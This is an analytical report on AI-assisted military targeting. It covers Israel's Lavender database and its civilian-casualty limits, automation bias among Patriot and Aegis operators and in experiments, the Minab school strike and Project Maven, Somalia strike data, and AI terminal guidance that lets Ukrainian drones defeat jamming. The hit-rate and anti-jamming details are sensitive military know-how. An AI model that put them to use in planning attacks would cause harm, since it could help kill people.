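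The officers then had to consider the other people in the house. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, traces the limit of 20 to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They sometimes risked up to five deaths, and rarely ten or more. The military tightened some rules from November 2023 and halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

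How well a limit of 20 works depends on the estimate that officers compare with it. According to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to the Times, officers routinely used a simple model. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left each sector, and assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. If 40 people lived in a building before the war and three quarters of the sector's residents had left, the model would give an estimate of ten. If two displaced families had moved in with relatives there, the true number might be 30, but the approving officer would still see ten. Power cuts could also silence the phones of residents who had stayed.

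The estimates also went out of date. In mid-November 2023, Israel struck a building to target a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed strikes afterward, so the people using the model had almost no way to learn how often it was wrong.

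### The Israeli military's account

In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that officers weigh the expected military advantage against civilian harm for each strike.

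IDF (2024), a longer account that the military last updated in October 2026, sets out the required procedure. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Nobody may identify a person as a target solely because Lavender lists him. The IDF argues that the tools make analysts better informed and reduce mistakes. That is plausible for an analyst who would otherwise search a dozen separate databases.

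Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with an earlier private lecture, given at Tel Aviv University in 2023 by the head of the data science and AI centre in the Israeli military's Unit 8200. He described a system that learns the features of known militants and rates other people by their similarity to them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to +972. He credited the system with finding missile squad commanders in 2021 and stressed that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing a different system from Lavender, but the IDF's statement denied using any system that makes such predictions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

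The rest of the disagreement arises partly because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the six officers describe what people around them did. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Sixteen people described databases, including Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants, which fits the IDF's description. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied between units. Some confirmed that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing, while three officers said that in other units a Lavender listing was enough. The military told the Times that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

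Some of the officers who spoke to the Times may also have spoken to +972, so the two investigations may not be fully independent. Together they still make it likely that some units attacked people based on little more than a Lavender listing. Nobody has shown how many units did so, or for how long. One of +972's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the approval to adopt Lavender's lists began around that time.

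The 20-second figure comes from one officer, B., describing his own work. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think that the first reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. B. said that he did dozens of checks a day, and even 60 would take only 20 minutes. If his account is right, the checks were short mostly because his superiors did not ask for longer ones. Another officer defended this openly, saying that for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it."

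### What the Army and the Navy taught their operators

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems show how much an organization can influence its operators' reliance on a machine. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, help to identify them, and can fire interceptors by themselves while a person supervises. In their CSET study, Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used this very similar automation.

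The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because crews have so little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills with little practice in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' trust in the system. Crews learned a habit of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

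In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents and blamed a series of human and technical failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the attack. The operators confirmed attacks on wrongly identified aircraft, which is strong evidence that a required approval can fail as a check.

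The Navy tended to favor its sailors' judgment over automation. Several qualified people help identify a radar contact on an Aegis ship, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warns them that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty.

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and expected an attack that weekend, reported a descending military one. They might have avoided the disaster by trusting the system more. But the manual that CSET quotes dates from 1991, so it isn't evidence of how this crew had learned to treat the system. Extreme stress may explain their mistake better than taught distrust does.

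Warnings on the screen are also only a partial remedy. When ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the crew put the aircraft into a stall. They received so many alerts at once that they found it very hard to work out what was happening. A targeting display that attached a caution to every icon could have much the same effect. Investigators and analysts also worried that pilots who rarely fly by hand lose the skill they need when the automation fails. Reviewers who rarely examine raw intelligence could similarly lose the skill to assess it.

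### Two experiments on trust

Experiments can separate the effect of advice from the confusion of a real operation. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The samples were representative, except that those from Russia and China included only city residents. Michael Horowitz also oversaw the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

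Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then did five practice rounds with feedback. Ten test rounds followed, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. After answering, the person usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

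People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation is that beginners distrust AI slightly too much, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and knowledgeable people are better balanced.

The peak in the middle supports part of this reading. The claim about beginners is weaker, because they switched more often than experts. The switching rate alone also can't show whether trust is misplaced, since changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. The better evidence is that among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of sensible switches rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

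In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
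| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of the trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of the trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. They also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, while the matched public sample barely reacted to that information. This suggests that some users pay attention to evidence about reliability when they receive it.

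The last row of the table probably exaggerates people's distrust of good advice, which the study presents as algorithm aversion. The study says it counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but its 1,592 trials are nearly all of the roughly 1,600 easier rounds with AI advice in the public sample. Many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had therefore probably already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

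It is also unclear whether training made the difference. West Point selects its cadets, and they did much better from the start than the public sample, which scored barely above chance during practice. The cadets also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common, and earned a small course bonus for it. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the results suggest such training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military now.

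A survey task like this can show that people follow wrong advice even when the right answer is in front of them, and that some groups do so less than others, but it can't give an error rate for combat. The participants made ten decisions in about 12 minutes, with no commander waiting and nobody's life at risk. They also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting officer usually sees the software's proposal first and has no earlier judgement to defend. The study also could not measure errors of omission.

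The advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than a useful military system would be. This matters because people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate program than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera cited in the cadet study. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. More accurate software may therefore leave people worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

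### Whether better reviewers are enough

Defenders of these systems have good replies to the charge that software spoils human judgement. Unaided people also make terrible mistakes, as the strikes at Dayr az Zawr and in Kabul showed. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Some people ignore a machine that is right, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely than they can. The paper argues that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, and that testing, training and doctrine do more good.

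These replies are persuasive about a single decision, but they do not settle the worry about volume, because the number of wrong strikes depends on the number of decisions as well as the error rate. Suppose a staff without software approves 50 targets a day and gets 20% wrong, which makes 10 mistakes. With software and trained reviewers, it approves 1,000 a day and gets only 5% wrong, but that makes 50 mistakes.

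The faster force's effect on total harm depends on whether the list of targets is fixed. If the enemy has 5,000 real positions and the attacker will strike that number of targets in any case, an error rate of 5% instead of 20% means 250 mistakes over the whole war instead of 1,000. The only effect of speed is then that the strikes happen earlier, which may end the war sooner. But if the force uses its new capacity to add less important or less certain targets, total mistakes can rise even as the software improves.

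In Gaza, the list of targets grew. The air force used up much of its pre-war bank of vetted targets within days, according to Kingsley, and five officers said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day. One of +972's sources recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Israel had political and military reasons for widening its campaign that were independent of the software, but without the software it would have struggled to find tens of thousands of junior militants to consider as targets.

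Training can help with a reviewer's attitude, but it can't supply the missing date on an old report or extend an 86-second check to two hours. To give reviewers more time, commanders have to limit approvals to the number their staff can check, or have them spend more time on some targets than others. Checking a launcher that a drone is filming in an empty field may take only a minute, while checking a suspected militant's family home may take most of a day. The launcher may fire while someone is still reading the file, so a sensible limit would be looser for urgent threats than for a man asleep at home.

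A force could also test its reviewers by slipping known false targets into the queue, with a safeguard against anyone firing at them, and counting how many the reviewers reject at different speeds. If they rejected 80% with half an hour per target and 20% with 90 seconds, a commander would know that the faster pace let through four times as many false targets. No armed force appears to have published such a figure.

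## What is known about civilian deaths in AI-supported strikes

Without published tests of reviewers, outsiders have to judge AI-supported targeting mainly by the strikes that went wrong. For most of those strikes, they know roughly who died but not what the software contributed.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They spoke anonymously about a report that the Pentagon has not published, so outsiders can't check their account against it.

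The school stood on land that used to belong to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force. Satellite images suggest that the walls and entrances separating the two were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. At least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not linked to the main database used for targeting.

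Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan outlet's summary of earlier reporting, credits The New York Times with finding that US Central Command took the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility. The coordinates seem to have been accurate, but the label was about ten years out of date, an error that a better missile could not have corrected.

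As the war approached, planners wanted targets that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on the list. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists and checking that the targets served the operation's aims had taken staff hours in earlier wars, but much of this work took several minutes with Maven.

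Former military officials told Albergotti that human reviewers would normally have checked the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. It is unclear what the reviewers of this target did. Albergotti writes that without older images for comparison, they would have had little reason to doubt the label. But a recent image might have made them suspicious if it showed the football pitch and the play markings.

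Specialists in preventing civilian harm could also have checked the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of their teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten to one. No member of these teams reviewed the school, which officials blamed on the cuts and on a decision to leave the specialists out of the planning. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory, and nobody knows whether it would have caught the error.

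Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 180. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's general prosecutor gave a final count of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Higher figures mostly date from the first weeks. Livingstone cited UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 deaths, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180, which nobody had independently confirmed.

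Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva first said that 150 students had died, according to Stewart and Ali in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. The prosecutor later gave a figure of 120, which is some evidence that Iranian officials were not simply inflating the toll.

### Old intelligence or too much trust in software

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed it on outdated human intelligence. They said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Crootof (2026), a law professor, also thinks bad data was the likely cause, but in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* she mainly blames the Pentagon for a poor decision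 process and for scrapping its protections for civilians.

The officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that another cause was that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

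The two explanations fit together. Old intelligence explains how the wrong label got onto the target list, and misplaced trust in Maven helps explain why it stayed there. If the staff saw no warning and assumed that someone or something had checked the entry, they made an error of omission even though the software worked as its maker intended. Palantir's statement can be true even if the way the military used Maven contributed to the deaths.

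The inquiry's officials probably deserve more weight on this point than Albergotti's sources, since they had access to the investigation and spoke six months later. But they are unnamed, and their summary leaves out how many staff relied on Maven and whether any of them handled this target. No public evidence shows that Maven misread an image of the school or that a language model invented something about it.

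Some people blamed AI before there was much evidence either way. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, stated on 13 March that Maven's recommendations had contributed to the attack. The Pentagon announced its formal investigation the same day.

### What the Pentagon has released

President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school. In mid-March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate, and promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency.

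In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials were saying the main report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers then told some staff it would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. Newsweek wrote on 26 November that the findings had still not been released.

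The Pentagon has confirmed that it is investigating, but has not published its conclusions or any account of how its staff used Maven. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. In June, senators also sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the report arrived, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

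In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It could reach that conclusion without knowing what Maven had displayed, because the school was plainly visible.

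### Barisha and a student in Iraq

At Barisha in 2019, the Maven software seems to have been right about what it detected. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most American surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected a vehicle some 300 metres away. The survivor, Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, said that he and two friends had been working at an olive press. The attack killed the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

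The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review in response to an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book on the project.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, people decided it was a threat, and two civilians were killed as a result. A better detector would have found the vehicle too. The detection would count as a success in an accuracy score for vehicle detection, and a soldier on the raid would also have considered it a success if the men had been armed. To learn whether such detections do more good than harm, an investigator would need to know how many of the vehicles that only the software detected turned out to be hostile. The military has not published that figure.

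In another case, Central Command has given conflicting answers about whether it used AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's programs had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. The military acknowledged killing him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

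When reporters asked about the software, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described. If the second answer is right, the military kept no record linking the software to particular strikes and could not calculate Maven's error rate, even for its own use. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

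### Somalia before and after Maven

Since single cases reveal so little, Shabibi looked for a pattern across many strikes. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Airwars and The Intercept jointly published the study on 18 November 2026. It compares the two years before Maven's programs reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

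| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and about 19 from more deaths per strike.

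The rise in harmful strikes from one in seven to one in five may also be due to chance. It is based on roughly 9 of 64 strikes before and a little over 30 of 153 after, and with numbers this small, a gap of that size could easily arise even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The rules for strikes in Somalia changed in the same year that Maven arrived. Shortly before its arrival, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven.

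Later strike counts in Somalia suggest that policy affected the number of strikes more than software did. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in President Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. Strikes fell by about three quarters under Biden, although Maven had spread widely through the US military by then. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that a larger investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes. That investigation used Airwars' data too, so it is not a fully independent check.

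It is also doubtful that troops in Somalia used Maven much at first. Kraus recounts that the special operations troops there found the early software useless and disconnected it, and only later found it helpful at times. Some of the strikes in the "after" column therefore probably took place while Maven was switched off. The comparison separates strikes by the software's delivery date rather than by whether troops were using it.

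The study can't establish that Maven caused the extra deaths, and Shabibi writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" as long as the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The Somali figures don't support Palantir's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. If Maven made strikes in Somalia safer in those two years, the improvement was too small to offset everything else that changed.

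### Why the software's share is hard to measure

Ideally, a researcher would compare strikes that used the software with similar strikes that did not. Secrecy prevents this in Somalia. In Iran, there may be almost no strikes without the software to use for comparison, since Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

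The large number of strikes also makes the error rate hard to determine. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 13 mistaken strikes, and one in 100 would mean about 130. Minab is consistent with either rate. With this many strikes, the number of mistakes could rise even if targeting had not become less reliable.

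Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, on how much faster target planning has become. He said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while for Iran one person did the equivalent work on twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from at least 50 hours of work per target to less than two and a half minutes. Sankar was promoting a product, and analysts had probably vetted many of the Iranian targets in earlier years. But at that pace, the planner would have had little time to question an old label.

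Official investigations often omit information that researchers need. After a strike near El Buur in Somalia on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2019). The Pentagon's inquiry nevertheless found that the troops had followed standard procedures, according to The Intercept (2023). In early 2020, those two deaths were still the only civilian casualties the command acknowledged from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars' minimum for the two years after Maven's arrival is about 40 times that number.

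Part of that gap comes from different standards of proof. Airwars records credible allegations, while Africa Command accepts a death only if the evidence shows that it was more likely than not responsible. In 2026 it applied this standard to reports that 10 to 12 civilians had died around the Somali town of Jamaame, and did not accept responsibility. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* (2026) notes that the command did not specify whether it had interviewed witnesses. Some of the doubt was reasonable, because there was ground fighting at the same time. Still, a researcher who relied on local reports might record 12 deaths there that official counts leave out.

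Official counts can also change long after a strike. In August 2026 the United States accepted that two of its strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). A study of AI and civilian harm that used the official figures from 2025 would have missed all of these deaths.

### Whether software could have found the school

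Albergotti thinks AI with automated checks of images and public records would probably not have made the mistake at Minab. Research on earlier wars makes this plausible. Crootof cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) sorted thousands of incidents by what had gone wrong, to find the problems AI could help solve.

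In response to Minab, Palantir has added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools have already caught some anomalies. Palantir built them within months, so it could probably have built them before the war if the Pentagon had asked. This further supports Albergotti's view of what AI can do, but also the critics' complaint that the Pentagon used AI to compile target lists faster before using it to check them.

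Suppose that 1% of 13,000 listed targets, or 130, have become civilian sites. A program that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag about 117 civilian sites and 640 correctly listed targets. Reviewers would then have about 760 files to examine closely instead of 13,000. At two hours per file, 20 teams working around the clock could finish in a little over three days. They would still miss 13 civilian sites, and might miss more if they came to trust every file the program had not flagged.

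The Minab site was a good candidate for such a check because it was a fixed place that had been on file for years, the changes were visible in satellite images, and the school had a public website. No launcher was about to fire, so nobody had to decide within minutes. A program could also have used the analyst's 2019 remarks, but only if someone had connected it to the system that held them.

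## How drones take over the last part of an attack

Maven is used mostly before a commander orders a strike. On the front in Ukraine, software also steers many drones through the last stretch of flight, to a target that a pilot has already marked. Engineers call this terminal guidance. Both armies want it mainly because jamming often cuts the pilot's link to the drone just before impact.

### Why the signal fails at the end

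The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one for the camera picture and one for steering commands. A jammer blocks both by transmitting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in ten seconds, so a pilot can fly for a quarter of an hour without trouble and lose the drone just before it reaches the target.

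Hills and buildings can also break the link by blocking radio signals as a drone descends, and Ukraine's jammers interfere with its own drones. The Hornet, an attack drone with a longer range, communicates through SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from them, according to UNIAN's August 2026 summary of a Business Insider article. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds. A lorry travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 20 to 30 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the lorry has already left.

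### The attack at Borysivka

In 2025, a Ukrainian surveillance drone spotted what seemed to be a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, an occupied village near the Russian border. Another pilot tried twice to hit the site with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped both attempts, according to a New York Times report by C.J. Chivers that the AI Incident Database excerpts. For the third attempt, the crew used a Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google.

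A pilot with the call sign Lipa flew the Bumblebee drone to the village. His navigator, Bober, compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed they had found the right building. Lipa locked the drone onto it and flipped a switch that handed control to the software. According to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, the Bumblebee dived and lost contact with its crew near the ground. The software kept the building in the camera frame and continued to correct the drone's course and speed. A second drone filmed the Bumblebee hitting the outer wall and exploding. It is unclear whether the attack hurt any soldiers, but Lipa expected the Russian team to move.

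People found the target, identified it and decided to attack before the software took over. The software added no evidence about who was in the warehouse.

The TFL-1, an add-on module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, works similarly. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and one program then tracked it in the video while another flew the drone.

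Like data-fusion software, these programs can lose track of an object. In video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Simple software follows a patch of pixels, which changes when a vehicle drives into shade. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that his newer software recognises the vehicle itself and can follow it through shadows and tree cover. Accuracy was still limited when CSIS did its interviews. A drone would probably hit a tank, but might miss its weakest point and disable it without destroying it.

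### How much the hit rate improves

CSIS reports that letting software fly the final approach raises the share of drones that hit from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, one hit takes an average of about five to ten drones without the software and fewer than two with it.

| Share of drones that hit | Drones per hit | Drones for 100 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 5 | 500 |
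| 70% | 1.4 | 143 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 125 |

This fits the study's statement that crews can often manage with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study's claim that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed is true only for a starting success rate of about 20%. From 10%, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

The percentages come from interviews. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but the study doesn't give the number of flights, the mix of targets or the definition of a hit. It also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without help. For them, a rise to 70–80% would multiply their hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7. If Ukraine gave the first modules to its best crews, part of the reported gain came from their skill.

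The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches ten drones, four crash before the pilot can mark a target, and five of the remaining six hit. The hit rate is 83% of marked targets but 50% of launches. A commander deciding how many drones to order needs the second figure, though a manufacturer can truthfully advertise the first.

Manufacturers' figures are close to those from CSIS. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that his products had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80% in preliminary results. DroneXL (2026) gives a rate of over 70% for the Bumblebee. The president of Shield AI, an American company, claims 75% or more for munitions that use its software in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because CSIS interviewed both Azhnyuk and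 Shield AI, and companies have a reason to quote a number that customers already believe. Bondar herself later told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, was much more sceptical in June 2025. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said that pilots struggled to bring small drones close enough to a target, the software had trouble following moving vehicles, and the cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Only three months earlier, CSIS had reported an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. Products probably differed a great deal, so a figure from a good one is weak evidence of how the average one performed.

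A large improvement is still likely, since a drone that keeps flying after it loses the signal should hit more often than one that crashes. Nobody has published data good enough to show whether the typical hit rate is 40% or 80%, but Ukraine can justify buying the modules without it. Drones cost a few hundred dollars each, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, and the Kyiv Independent puts The Fourth Law's module at roughly $70. On a $350 drone, that adds a fifth to the price, so the module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 20% to 24%.

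### How common it was by late 2026

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither side was yet using such drones at scale. Later that year, the Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly as terminal guidance.

Other evidence from that winter suggests a slower spread. The Times investigation counted more than 80,000 AI-enhanced systems in the war, according to Dir.bg's *Военните AI дронове на Ерик Шмид постигат 70% успеваемост в Украйна*. That would be only 4% of one year's production at the 2024 rate. VTC News, retelling the same investigation, reports that drones flown entirely by people were still causing most of the casualties. Perhaps the feature was standard in that any unit could get it, but most of the drones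 launched didn't have it.

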